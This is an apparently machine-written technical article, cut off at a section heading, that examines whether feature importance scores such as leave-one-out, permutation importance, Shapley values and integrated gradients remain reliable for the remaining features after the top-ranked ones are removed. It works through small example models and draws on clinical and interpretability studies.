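# Whether feature importance scores stay reliable for the remaining features after the most important ones are removed

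## Scoring features, removing the strongest, and what "reliable" can mean

Feature importance methods score each input of a machine-learning model by how much it matters to the model's predictions. These inputs, called features, may be columns in a table, words or regions of an image. Researchers also apply the methods to internal components of neural networks. People use the scores to explain single decisions, look for faults in a model and decide which data are worth collecting. Most readers treat the scores as a ranking, but a problem arises when someone removes the top feature and keeps using the rest of the list.

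Alkam, Tarshizi and Van Benschoten (2026), in *Risk Stratification for In-Hospital Mortality in Alzheimer's Disease*, trained a model on US hospital records from 2017 to predict which patients with Alzheimer's disease would die during their stay. They scored its features with SHAP, a popular method based on the Shapley values described below. Palliative care, acute respiratory failure, do-not-resuscitate orders, sepsis, acute kidney injury and age had the most influence. Palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders are problematic predictors because they mostly show that clinicians already expect the patient to die, and they are often missing at admission, when a warning would be most useful. An analyst could simply cross both off the list and treat acute respiratory failure as the most important remaining feature.

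Alkam and colleagues instead dropped the two features, trained a new model and computed the scores again. The new model's AUROC was 0.811, down from 0.887. (AUROC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived; guessing gives 0.5.) Respiratory failure, sepsis, age and kidney injury led the new list, so crossing the two features off the old list would have identified the same top features. Urinary tract infection and transfer from another facility also emerged among the leading contributors, behind those four.

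Crossing off would have failed in a smaller study of diabetic kidney disease. *Predicting and explaining poor prognosis in diabetic kidney disease* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) used data from 168 patients to predict death, dialysis or transplant. In three of the four models examined, the top feature was eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood. In one of the three, a logistic regression, the blood proteins albumin and C3 came next. When the researchers removed eGFR and retrained, creatinine took first place in all three models. Laboratories usually calculate eGFR from creatinine, so the two carry much of the same information. Qian and colleagues report that the ranks of albumin and C3 stayed stable, which they take as confirmation of their scores, but the old regression list would still have given the wrong next leader.

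Removing a feature sometimes corrects a known artefact. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) examines models that detect past heart attacks from survey answers. Two of the predictors, an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary disease and a chest scan, may well be consequences of the heart attack. Removing both lowered the AUROC of each of ten models by about 0.05.

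### How the common scores work

D is the full set of features, and u(S) is the model's output, or its accuracy, when only the features in S are available. The **leave-one-out score** of feature i is u(D) − u(D without i). Occlusion is the version in which the analyst replaces the feature with zero or another neutral value, such as a grey square on a photograph, and reruns the same model. It needs only one extra run per feature. Each of these scores measures the effect of removing one feature from an otherwise complete input, so it doesn't measure the feature's effect after another feature has been removed.

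**Permutation importance** scores each feature over a whole dataset. The analyst shuffles one column across the rows, which breaks its link with the outcome, and records how much accuracy the unchanged model loses. Correlated features can lower each other's scores. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with measurements of wheat kernels. A kernel's compactness is a function of its area and perimeter, so compactness scores almost zero when those two columns are present, although on its own it helps to tell the varieties apart.

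**Gradient** methods look at the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output f changes as feature i changes slightly. A slope can be close to zero where the output has levelled off, even if the feature did most of the work of getting it there. Integrated gradients deal with this by adding up slopes along a straight path from a neutral baseline x′ to the real input x:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

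The scores of all features then sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Some evaluators use that sum to test faithfulness, or how well scores reflect what the model relies on. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, points out that any method with completeness passes this test trivially. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the individual scores are correct.

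**Shapley values** come from game theory. Imagine adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much u rises when feature i arrives; its Shapley value is the average rise. With two features, the value of the first is

½ [u({1}) − u(∅)] + ½ [u({1, 2}) − u({2})]

A Shapley value averages over orders of adding features, including those in which the dominant feature has not yet been added. It therefore includes some information about how a weaker feature performs without the dominant one, but combines it with the weaker feature's contributions in the other orders, and nobody can recover the separate parts from the final number. An exact calculation may need u for all 2ᵈ subsets of d features, so practical tools usually approximate.

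### Three choices behind a removal-based score

Leave-one-out, permutation and Shapley scores all measure the effect of removing features. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 published methods differ only in how they remove features, which output they measure and how they summarise the effects. The table compares four common methods on these three choices. LOCO (leave one covariate out) is leave-one-out with a new model trained for each removal, and KernelSHAP is a widely used version of SHAP.

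| Method | How it removes features | Output it watches | How it summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Sets them to zero | Prediction for one input | One removal at a time |
| Permutation importance | Substitutes values from other rows | Error over the dataset | One removal at a time |
| LOCO | Trains a separate model without them | Error over the dataset | One removal at a time |
| KernelSHAP | Averages over values from other rows | Prediction for one input | Shapley value |

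How features are removed matters most for what follows. Replacing them with zeros or grey squares can produce an off-distribution input, unlike anything in the training data, and the model's response to it may be arbitrary. Drawing replacement values that fit the remaining features keeps the input realistic, but it also lets those features substitute for the missing one.

Changing any of the three choices can reorder a ranking even when no features have been removed. The method therefore has to stay the same when comparing scores before and after a removal. Otherwise, the analyst cannot tell whether the removal or the method changed the scores.

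### Reusing, masking and retraining

After removing the strongest feature, an analyst can score the remaining features in three ways, and published work does not always make clear which was used.

The approach that takes the least computation is to **reuse the original ranking** with the top feature removed. The scores still describe how the model used its features when all of them were present, so they remain valid if that is what the analyst wants to know. If the analyst uses them to judge the reduced set, they are a prediction of how important the remaining features will be, and that prediction may be wrong.

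The analyst can also **recompute on the unchanged model**, masking the dominant feature and scoring the others again. This shows what the existing model relies on when the feature is missing, which an operator needs to know if a sensor fails or a form is incomplete. Masking doesn't change the model's parameters, so if Qian and colleagues had masked eGFR in their original logistic regression, the weight on creatinine would have stayed the same.

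Or the analyst can **recompute after retraining**, fitting a new model to data without the feature. The new model can put more weight on creatinine. Its scores show what a model can extract from the remaining data, so they suit someone who is about to build and use the reduced model, but they are weak evidence about the old one. *Iterative subtraction method for Feature Ranking* (2019) acknowledges this limit of its own kind of procedure, noting that retraining can reveal which features matter in the data but may not reveal which ones a given trained model relies on.

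*Semi-knockoffs* (2026), a paper on statistical tests of importance, gives definitions of two scores that illustrate the difference between masking and retraining. Both scores subtract the full model's error from the error without feature j. LOCO gets the error without j by training a model without that feature. Conditional feature importance uses the original model but replaces j with a value that is plausible given the other features. The two scores can differ for the same feature in the same dataset without either being wrong.

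*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) takes a similar position on a narrower question, which of two ways to average out absent features in Shapley values. It argues that one makes the scores "true to the model" and the other "true to the data", and that neither is right in general, so the choice depends on the application. The same is true of masking and retraining. What another model might have learned matters little to a regulator examining a lending model already in use, but it matters a great deal to a hospital choosing which blood tests to pay for.

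### Order, size and the next removal

"Reliable" has at least three meanings here, and scores can pass on one and fail on another.

In the weakest sense, importance scores are reliable if the remaining features keep their **order**. They mostly did in *Smartphone-Based Physical Performance and Multidimensional Determinants of Self-Reported Knee Pain*, a study of older adults. The top feature was a questionnaire item about pain and discomfort. After the researchers removed it, an overall score from the same questionnaire ranked first, and the next-ranked variables (housing, walking and body mass index) stayed the same.

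Rank agreement after a removal needs a baseline for comparison, because importance scores are partly noise. Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to perturbed inputs, on one model whose true importances they could read off exactly. They measured agreement between LIME's ranking and the true one with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. LIME's agreement levelled off at about 0.63 with no features removed. A ranking from such a method could therefore look unstable after a removal for unrelated reasons.

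A stricter requirement is that the **sizes** of the scores stay the same. Suppose three remaining features score 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 at first, and 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10 after recomputation. Their order is unchanged, but the top score has gone from one and a half times the second to more than twice it. Anyone who reads scores as shares of responsibility, or who keeps only features above a threshold, may decide differently as a result.

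The most practical test of a score is whether it predicts the effect of the next removal. The scores in the knee-pain study did badly on this test, as excluding the highest-ranked feature raised the best model's AUROC by just 0.001. Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, found something similar in a widely used dataset on customers who leave a telephone company. A version of SHAP for tree models ranked total charges ninth, on a par with features that contribute real signal, yet removing the column lowered accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points. Total charges are almost exactly the monthly charge multiplied by the months of service, and both columns remained in the data.

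Roy concludes that the redundant column corrupts the SHAP-based interpretation, which is slightly too strong. SHAP measured how much the column changed the predictions of a model that included it, while the accuracy test measured how well prediction worked without it. A model can rely on a column even if it could have predicted about as well without it. Still, a high score doesn't guarantee that removing a feature will reduce accuracy.

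### Removing the strongest first or the weakest first

The order of removal also affects what an experiment can show. The usual test of faithfulness is a deletion curve, which tracks the model's output as features disappear one after another. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, define it in both directions. If L is the largest number of pixels masked, the score is the average output over the L steps:

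(1/L) × [m(x₁) + m(x₂) + … + m(x_L)]

Here m(x_k) is the model's output for the chosen class after k pixels are removed. With a good ranking, the average is low when the most important pixels are removed first, because the output drops sharply, and high when the least important are removed first, because the output barely changes.

Removing the strongest features first can favour a different method from removing the weakest first. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) divided each image into 196 patches and masked them one by one in both orders. On the ImageNet photographs, AGCAM did best when the strongest patches were masked first, scoring 0.161 against 0.165 for the paper's own method, BiCAM (lower is better). BiCAM was ahead when the weakest were masked first, with 0.548 against 0.530 (higher is better). The paper subtracts one result from the other to get a single faithfulness score,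 which doesn't show this reversal.

Much of the evidence on shrinking feature sets comes from removing the weakest features first, because people who prune a model usually start with what seems useless. *An Empirical Study of Feature Selection Granularity* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which scores all the features, drops the lowest, rescores the rest, and repeats until none remain. The features that survive longest rank highest, so the dominant ones stay in place for nearly the whole run. Good results from this procedure support rescoring as a way to prune, but they are barely a test of how the weaker features behave once the dominant ones are gone.

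Strongest-first curves come closer to testing the scores of the remaining features. However, Gevaert and colleagues mask at most 15% of the pixels, to limit off-distribution effects, so their strongest-first score leaves at least 85% untested. Running the curve to the end does reach the weaker features, but by then most of the image is masked and the output may not be able to fall much further.

There are three competing views on what an analyst should do after removing a dominant feature. The first is to keep the original ranking, because it describes the model people use. The second is to recompute the scores after each removal, because the old scores describe a set of features that no longer exists. The third is to treat every score as relative to the features present when it was computed, which means there was never a single ranking to keep or correct.

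## How removing one feature changes the scores of the others

When a dominant feature is removed, a remaining feature's score changes only if that feature's effect on the output depends on whether the dominant feature is present. This holds under all three views, although they differ on what an analyst should do after the removal. Two small models show the two basic ways this dependence can arise. Both have three inputs, all equal to 1, and masking an input sets it to 0.

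- The **backup model** is f = max(3x₁, 2x₂) + c·x₃. The output includes whichever of 3x₁ and 2x₂ is larger, so x₂ adds nothing while x₁ is present and takes over when x₁ is gone. The constant c is 0.5 unless stated otherwise.
- The **joint model** is f = 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂ + 0.5x₃. Here x₂ has an effect only in combination with x₁.

### Separate effects and interactions

As before, D is the full set of features and u(S) is the output when only the features in S are available. Any such u can be split into one amount, m(T), for each group of features T:

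u(S) = sum of m(T) over all groups T inside S

For a single feature, m is what the feature adds to the baseline output on its own. For a pair, it is what remains of the joint effect after subtracting the separate ones:

m({1, 2}) = u({1, 2}) − u({1}) − u({2}) + u(∅)

Larger groups follow the same pattern of alternating signs, m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|R|) u(R), where R runs over all subsets of T. Mathematicians call this the Möbius transform, and game theorists call m(T) the **dividend** of T. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, a paper on how AI agents can value their stored memories, describes a dividend as the value a group creates together that no smaller group within it creates. A dividend of two or more features is an interaction.

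In the backup model, the single-feature dividends are 3, 2 and c. The pair x₁ and x₂ has a dividend of −2 because the two features together produce 3, which is 2 less than the sum of their separate effects. In the joint model, the single-feature dividends are 3, 0 and 0.5, and the same pair has a dividend of +2. All other dividends are zero.

A feature's leave-one-out score is the sum of the full dividends of every group that includes it. Its Shapley value adds up the same dividends, but first divides each one equally among the group's members, so the feature gets half of each pair's dividend and a third of each trio's.

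### The interaction identity

When the features in a set C are present, adding a feature i from outside C changes the output by u(C with i) − u(C). Dividends of groups that don't include i appear in both terms and cancel, which leaves the dividends of groups made up of i and any members of C. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) derives this step, and the effect of removing a feature follows from it.

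With everything present, the leave-one-out score of i is the sum of all dividends that include i. After the analyst removes a set R, only the dividends that include i and no member of R are left. Subtracting the old score from the new one gives

new score − old score = −(sum of m(T) over all T that include i and at least one member of R)

This holds exactly for any model and any number of removed features. A negative dividend means that the features overlap. Losing a negative dividend raises the remaining feature's score, and losing a positive one lowers it.

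Nobody can list all the dividends of a large model, since d features have 2ᵈ of them. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, a method for finding backup components in language models, get the same shift by starting from the complete model and measuring damage. Let g(M) be the drop in output from removing the set M. When the analyst removes one feature r, the score of i shifts by

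g({i, r}) − g({i}) − g({r})

which is the damage from removing both beyond the sum of the separate damages. If several features go, the shift is the sum of all the interactions, of every order, that link i to one or more of them. These interactions come from g, so individually they differ from the dividends, but their total is the same shift that the identity gives.

An analyst can find the total interaction between feature i and the removed features without computing each interaction separately, by scoring i with the removed features present, scoring it again with them absent, and subtracting. Gong and colleagues count two runs for each remaining feature, plus two shared by all of them. Individual interactions can cancel out in the total, so a score that doesn't change after one removal doesn't prove that the features don't interact.

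The identity also implies that feature j overtakes a higher-ranked feature i if the removal raises j's score relative to i's by more than the original gap between them. Although a large shift may preserve the order when both scores move together, a small one may therefore be enough to reverse two features that were nearly tied.

### The two models worked through

The table compares the scores of all three features with the scores of x₂ and x₃ after masking x₁.

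| Model and score | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₂ without x₁ | x₃ without x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, c = 0.5, leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Backup, c = 0.5, Shapley | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Backup, c = 1.5, leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Backup, c = 1.5, Shapley | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Joint, leave-one-out | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Joint, Shapley | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

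Removing x₁ from the backup model with c = 0.5 raises the leave-one-out score of x₂ by 2 and leaves the score of x₃ unchanged. Because x₂ was only 0.5 below x₃, it now ranks higher. An analyst who had dropped x₂ as useless and later lost x₁ would have discarded the only replacement for x₁.

Shapley values do better here. They give x₂ half of its overlap with x₁ from the start, so x₂ begins at 1, ahead of x₃, and removing x₁ only widens its lead. At c = 1.5, however, x₃ starts ahead of x₂, by 1.5 to 1, and ends up behind it, by 1.5 to 2. In general, the leave-one-out order of x₂ and x₃ reverses for any c between 0 and 2. Shapley values average over the orders in which features can be added, which halves that range to c between 1 and 2.

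At c = 1.5, x₁ has the highest Shapley value but x₃ has the highest leave-one-out score, so an analyst using leave-one-out scores would have removed x₃ first instead of x₁.

In the joint model, both kinds of score rank x₂ above x₃. That ranking is wrong once x₁ is removed, because the importance of x₂ came entirely from its product with x₁ and so drops to zero.

Scores measured one at a time also mispredict the effect of removing several features together. For the backup model, the leave-one-out scores of x₁ and x₂ add up to 1, but removing both causes a loss of 3. For the joint model, the scores add up to 7, but the loss is 5. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version for activation patching, which replaces a network component's output with the value it had on a different input. The joint effect of patching several components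 equals the sum of their single effects plus an interaction for every subset of two or more, and measurements of single components don't include those interactions.

### When the scores stay fixed

An additive model, whose output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, has no interactions between features. Each feature's leave-one-out score therefore equals its Shapley value, and removing other features changes neither, so the original ranking holds exactly for every subset of the features.

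Whether a model is additive depends on which output the analyst measures. A logistic regression adds up its features' contributions on the log-odds scale and then converts the total into a probability. Suppose x₁ adds 3 to the log-odds and x₂ adds 1, starting from zero. Removing x₂ from the full input lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.95. If x₁ has already been removed, removing x₂ lowers it from 0.73 to 0.50, almost eight times as much, although its effect on the log-odds is 1 in both cases. Removing x₁ can therefore change the size of the remaining features' scores on the probability scale but not their order, because higher log-odds always convert to a higher probability.

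The conversion creates interactions because it is curved. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that, for smooth functions, the interaction between a component and the rest of the network is at most the distance the component moves, times the distance the rest moves, times the greatest curvature in between. Interactions are therefore small when the input changes little, and also when the network's parts simply add. Of 129 small transformers built by Tracr, a compiler that turns readable programs into network weights, 99 had interactions below 0.00001 for every component and input tested. Tracr stores each variable separately, which trained networks have no reason to do, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that tests on compiled models probably don't reflect the interactions in real ones.

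The size of an interaction also depends on the replacement value. If the analyst masks x₁ in the joint model with 0.5 instead of 0, the product 2x₁x₂ still equals 1, and x₂ keeps a higher score than x₃. Neither replacement value is correct unless the analyst has a reason to study the kind of absence it represents.

The identity holds for any rule that assigns a number to each set of features, so it also covers retraining, where u(S) is the accuracy of a model fitted using only the features in S. The interactions then include the effects of refitting, and correlated predictors can have large interactions even if every fitted model is additive.

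### How far a score can move

An analyst may not know which features will be missing later. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, offer a way to describe all the possibilities at once. They measure how much adding feature i reduces the prediction error in each possible context, that is, for each set of other features already present. Then they split the largest gain into three parts:

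- **unique**: the smallest gain in any context
- **redundant**: the gain with no other feature present, minus the smallest gain
- **synergistic**: the largest gain, minus the gain with no other feature present

If gain is measured as the rise in output, x₂ splits into 0, 2 and 0 in the backup model and 0, 0 and 2 in the joint model. When c = 0.5, x₃ splits into 0.5, 0 and 0 in both models.

A feature's recomputed leave-one-out score always lies between its smallest and largest gains. If one feature's smallest gain exceeds another's largest, removing other features can't change which of the two ranks higher. In the backup model, x₃ therefore stays ranked above x₂ whenever c exceeds 2. Finding these limits for a feature requires measuring its gain in all 2ᵈ⁻¹ contexts. A sample of contexts may miss the extremes, so sampled limits tend to be too narrow and make a ranking look more stable than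 it is.

A single signed number for each pair of features is a poor guide to how removing one changes the other's score, as Aghilar and colleagues show with three random bits whose output is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Knowing only one or two of the bits does not help predict the output. When all three are present, each has a leave-one-out score of 1/2 in squared error, and masking any one reduces the other two scores to zero. Indices that assign interactions strictly by group size give zero for every pair, because the whole effect comes from all three bits together. Other indices spread the effect over the pairs and give values of 1/4 or −1/4.

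An analyst who checked those pair scores for interactions could wrongly conclude that the ranking was safe. The damage formula gives the right answer because it starts from the full input. Removing two bits together does 1/2 damage, and so does removing either one alone, so the formula gives 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 = −1/2, which equals the shift.

### Balanced contributions

Masking x₁ changes the score of x₂, and masking x₂ changes the score of x₁. For Shapley values the two changes are always equal. The game theorist Myerson, in *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules*, established the property in 1980 while studying how players in a cooperative game should divide their gains. If player j withdraws from all joint planning, player i's payoff changes, and Myerson calls the difference j's contribution to i. An allocation has **balanced contributions** if j's contribution to i always equals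 i's contribution to j. With φ for a Shapley value, the property for features is

φᵢ(D) − φᵢ(D without j) = φⱼ(D) − φⱼ(D without i)

Dividends give a short proof. Removing j deletes every dividend that includes j, so i loses its equal share of the dividends that include both. Removing i deletes the same shared dividends, so j loses the same amount. In his proof, Myerson likewise writes the change in one player's payoff as an expression that stays the same when i and j are swapped.

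In the backup model, removing x₁ raises the score of x₂ from 1 to 2, and removing x₂ raises the score of x₁ from 2 to 3. In the joint model, removing x₁ lowers the score of x₂ from 1 to 0, and removing x₂ lowers the score of x₁ from 4 to 3. Each of these changes is 1 point, but an interaction can account for a small share of a dominant feature's score and all of a weak feature's. In the joint model, x₁ loses a quarter of its score and x₂ loses all of it.

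Myerson's players leave the game, whereas a masked feature stays in the input with a neutral value. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, prove that the other features receive the same Shapley values either way when masking means substituting a fixed baseline. This is because a masked feature adds nothing, regardless of the order in which features are added.

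Leave-one-out scores also have balanced contributions. In the backup model, removing either x₁ or x₂ raises the other's score by 2. But leave-one-out scores lack completeness, which game theorists call efficiency. They sum to 1.5, while the model's output is 3.5. In *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities*, Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2025) restate Myerson's theorem that the Shapley value is the only rule with both properties.

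Efficiency also gives a quick check on a ranking before anyone rescores the remaining features. After x₁ is removed, their Shapley values must add up to the output without x₁, so their total changes by the Shapley value of x₁ minus its leave-one-out score. This change is 2 − 1 = 1 in the backup model and 4 − 5 = −1 in the joint model. A large change in either direction is a sign that the ranking may not hold. A change of zero is weaker evidence that it will hold, because individual gains and losses may cancel.

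Casajus and colleagues also describe a kind of removal, due to the economists Hart and Mas-Colell, that leaves the other Shapley values unchanged. The removed player remains available to every group, and its Shapley value within each group is subtracted from that group's value. When x₁ is removed this way from the backup model, x₂ has a value of 3 − 2 = 1, x₃ has a value of 3.5 − 3 = 0.5, and together they have a value of 3.5 − 2 = 1.5. Their Shapley values are 1 and 0.5, the same as in the original list. Crossing x₁ off that list is therefore correct if x₁ stays available to the model and only its share of the credit is removed, but this reasoning does not apply if x₁ is masked.

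### Meta-attributions

Baniecki and colleagues measure how much one feature influences another's score. They call this measure a **meta-attribution** and write the effect of feature j on the attribution of feature i as φⱼ→ᵢ. The method works with any attribution that an analyst can compute on masked inputs, including gradient-based ones.

The calculation keeps i present throughout and treats the other features as players in a game. The worth of a set of players is the score of i when only i and those players are unmasked. The Shapley value of j in this game is φⱼ→ᵢ. The score that i has with all other features masked is its pure individual effect, φᵢ→ᵢ. Since Shapley values add up to the whole, the parts add up to the original score:

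φᵢ = φᵢ→ᵢ + sum of φⱼ→ᵢ over all other features j

Keeping i present matters because varying it along with everything else mixes interactions into the individual effects. An older approach, which applies the Shapley value to its own output, has this problem. In the example below, it gives x₂ an individual effect of I/4, though x₂ has no effect on its own.

The example function is f = x₁ + x₁x₂², with a baseline of zero. The symbol I stands for the interaction x₁x₂². The table also includes gradient × input, which multiplies each feature's slope by its value.

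| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Effect of x₂ on x₁'s score | Effect of x₁ on x₂'s score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | x₁ + I | 2I | I | 2I |
| Integrated gradients | x₁ + I/3 | 2I/3 | I/3 | 2I/3 |
| Shapley value | x₁ + I/2 | I/2 | I/2 | I/2 |

All three methods give x₁ an individual effect of x₁ and x₂ an individual effect of zero, so x₂'s score depends entirely on x₁ in each case. The methods differ in how much each feature's score changes when the other is removed. Only the Shapley row has equal changes in both directions. Integrated gradients give x₂ twice as much of the interaction as x₁ because x₂ is squared, so they don't satisfy balanced contributions.

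Removing one feature can lower a second feature's score even when removing the second would raise the first's. Baniecki and colleagues applied meta-attributions to Google's language model Gemma 3, using AttnLRP, which traces an output back through the network to the input words. In a prompt about a chest scan, removing "embolism" would have lowered the score of "pulmonary", while removing "pulmonary" would have raised the score of "embolism". This couldn't happen with exact Shapley values when a single word is removed from the full prompt, because removing either word would have to change the other's score by the same amount in the same direction.

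With two features, φⱼ→ᵢ is exactly how much feature i's score falls when j is masked. With more than two, it is an average over sets of other features and can understate the drop. Take f = 6x₁x₂x₃ with all inputs at 1. Each feature has a Shapley value of 2, and masking any one of them reduces the other two values to zero. But the sum rule divides x₁'s value of 2 between x₂ and x₃, so each gets a meta-attribution of only 1. Meta-attributions are useful for finding which features depend on which, but the analyst still has to carry out a particular removal to learn how it changes a score.

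### A dormant backup can look irrelevant

The interaction identity compares scores before and after a removal. It doesn't provide a way to predict the later scores from the earlier ones, which in some cases is impossible.

Gong and colleagues prove this for what they call intact-state scores, which use only three facts about a component in the complete model: its activation, the slope of the output with respect to it, and the effect of removing it alone. In a simplified form of their construction, the output is

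q + (1 − q)·b

where q is 1 while the dominant component is present and 0 after its removal, and b is the activation of a backup. A third component, n, doesn't appear in the formula at all. Both b and n have an activation of 1. While q is 1, the output is 1 whatever b does, so the slope and the removal effect are zero for b, just as they are for n. Every intact-state score must rate the two equally. Once q is 0, removing b takes the output from 1 to 0, and removing n still does nothing.

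The backup model has the same problem. Its leave-one-out scores are identical to those of g = 2 + x₁ + 0.5x₃, which doesn't use x₂. Both models output 3.5 on the full input, 2.5 without x₁, 3.5 without x₂ and 3 without x₃, so the scores are 1, 0 and 0.5. But once x₁ has been removed, removing x₂ as well lowers the backup model's output by 2 and leaves g's unchanged.

Behnam's general method for finding such ambiguities treats each observed set of features as one equation for the unknown dividends, then looks for an "invisible change", an adjustment to the dividends that still satisfies every equation. For three features, the full input and the three single removals give four equations for eight unknowns, including the baseline output. Raising the baseline and the joint dividend of x₁ and x₂ by 2, and lowering the separate dividends of x₁ and x₂ by 2, turns the backup model into g and still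 satisfies all four equations. Masking x₁ and x₂ together distinguishes the two models, because the backup model then outputs 0.5 and g outputs 2.5.

Behnam's agents look up a fixed number of memories for each task, and he proves that no number of such records can determine the value of any single memory. For example, if every pair of four memories is looked up once, adding the same amount to each memory's value and subtracting twice that amount from the baseline leaves all six predicted results unchanged. An experiment that always leaves the same number of features unmasked has the same flaw.

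The proof by Gong and colleagues does not apply to Shapley values, because they use sets that lack the dominant component. In the construction above, Shapley values give b a value of 1/2 and n a value of 0. Integrated gradients also give b 1/2, since their path passes through intermediate values of q. But they fail on the backup model, where they give x₂ a score of zero. On the straight line from all zeros to all ones, 3x₁ is always larger than 2x₂, so the slope for x₂ is always zero.

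But even a complete list of Shapley values is not enough to predict how removing a feature will change the other scores. The three models below all have Shapley values of 2, 1 and 0.5.

| Model | Shapley values of x₁, x₂, x₃ | x₂ after masking x₁ | x₃ after masking x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(3x₁, 2x₂) + 0.5x₃ | 2, 1, 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃ | 2, 1, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x₁ + 2x₁x₂ + 0.5x₃ | 2, 1, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

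When x₁ is masked, the value of x₂ doubles in the first model, stays the same in the second and falls to zero in the third, where x₂ drops below x₃. The leave-one-out score of x₁ distinguishes the three models. It is 1, 2 and 3 respectively, so the values of the remaining features must shift by a total of +1, 0 and −1. Here x₂ is the only remaining feature whose value can change. With dozens of remaining features, the same check would give only their combined shift, and finding out which ones changed would require recomputing the scores with x₁ masked.

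## The case for keeping the original ranking

Keeping the original ranking can be the right choice, even though the complete model's scores are not enough to predict how the remaining scores will change after the top features are removed. The analyst may not need the new scores, or may be unable to estimate them well enough to improve on the original ones.

### The decision the model actually made

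Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, and the bank explains the refusal with scores computed from the whole application form. A year later, the bank stops asking for one item on the form. The explanation is still as accurate as it was when the bank sent it, because the refusal depended on the complete form. Scores recomputed without that item would describe a decision the bank never made, and scores from a retrained model would describe a different model from the one that refused the loan.

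In the backup model, f = max(3x₁, 2x₂) + c·x₃, the leave-one-out score of x₂ is 0 for the full input and 2 once x₁ is masked. Both scores are correct, but only the first is about the model's original decision.

The argument is stronger for leave-one-out scores than for Shapley values. Shapley values partly reflect inputs that lack several features, so they partly describe decisions that nobody made. Someone who wants a record of the actual decision has more reason to defend x₂'s leave-one-out score of 0 than its Shapley value of 1.

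### One order for the whole deletion curve

The usual tests of faithfulness also evaluate the original ranking. For the deletion curve that Gevaert and colleagues define, the evaluator ranks the pixels once and masks them in that order without changing the model. Rescoring the pixels after every step would test a series of rankings, so a good result would no longer show that the first ranking was faithful.

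For example, in the backup model with c = 1.5, the Shapley values of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 2, 1 and 1.5, so the original ranking removes x₁, then x₃, then x₂. Masking in that order reduces the output from 4.5 to 3.5, 2 and then 0, and these three masked outputs average 1.83. Rescoring after the first step puts x₂ ahead of x₃, so the outputs become 3.5, 1.5 and 0, which average 1.67. A lower average is better, so rescoring does better on this test even though the original Shapley values were exactly right for the full input.

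The same example shows why the convention is weak evidence for the original ranking. From the second step onwards, a deletion curve tests the original scores on inputs that have already lost features. A method can describe the complete input well and still get a poor curve, and the curve alone doesn't show whether the scores were wrong from the start or became inaccurate as features were removed.

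### Noise, cost and overfitting

An analyst who does want scores for the reduced set has to estimate them, and many methods involve random steps, such as shuffling a column or growing trees at random. Let σ² be the variance that these steps add to a score, and let δ be the true shift in the score after the removal. As an estimate of the new score, the old one has a mean squared error of δ² + σ². A fresh estimate of equal precision has an error of σ², so on average it is never worse. (Both also contain error from the data sample, which is left out here.)

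The noise argument therefore holds only if the fresh estimates are less precise than the original ones, which they are under a fixed computing budget. If the analyst splits the budget evenly over k rounds of removal, each round gets a kth of the runs and the variance of its scores is k times as large. One large initial estimate is then more accurate wherever δ² is less than (k − 1)σ², where δ is the shift in a feature's score after removal and σ² is the variance of the original estimate. With ten rounds, a score has to shift by more than three of the original standard errors before recomputing is more accurate.

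Removing features can also free up computing time. *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking* (2025) describes RAMPART, a method that scores features on small random samples of the rows and columns, discards the lower-scoring half and focuses computation on the rest. This helps identify the top few features, but it is less useful once the dominant feature is lost, because RAMPART may have discarded the next candidates after a brief initial scoring.

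Repeated elimination also makes noise more harmful, because a discarded feature doesn't come back. If a useful feature has an independent 1% chance of being discarded in each round, it has only a 37% chance of remaining after 100 rounds. A single ranking exposes it to that risk once.

Recomputing the ranking also increases the risk of overfitting, because each new ranking is another chance to mistake noise for signal. According to *Recursive Feature Elimination*, a chapter in the manual for the R modelling package caret, modellers often use the same training data to choose the predictors, fit the model and judge the result. A column of noise that happens to correlate with the outcome then ranks well and lowers the measured error, and the mistake becomes apparent only on new data. The chapter recommends repeating the whole procedure, including selection, inside an outer round of cross-validation.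 This gives a reliable estimate of the damage but doesn't prevent it. A fixed ranking needs the same check, because deciding where to cut the list is also a form of selection.

### Fixed and recomputed rankings in random forests

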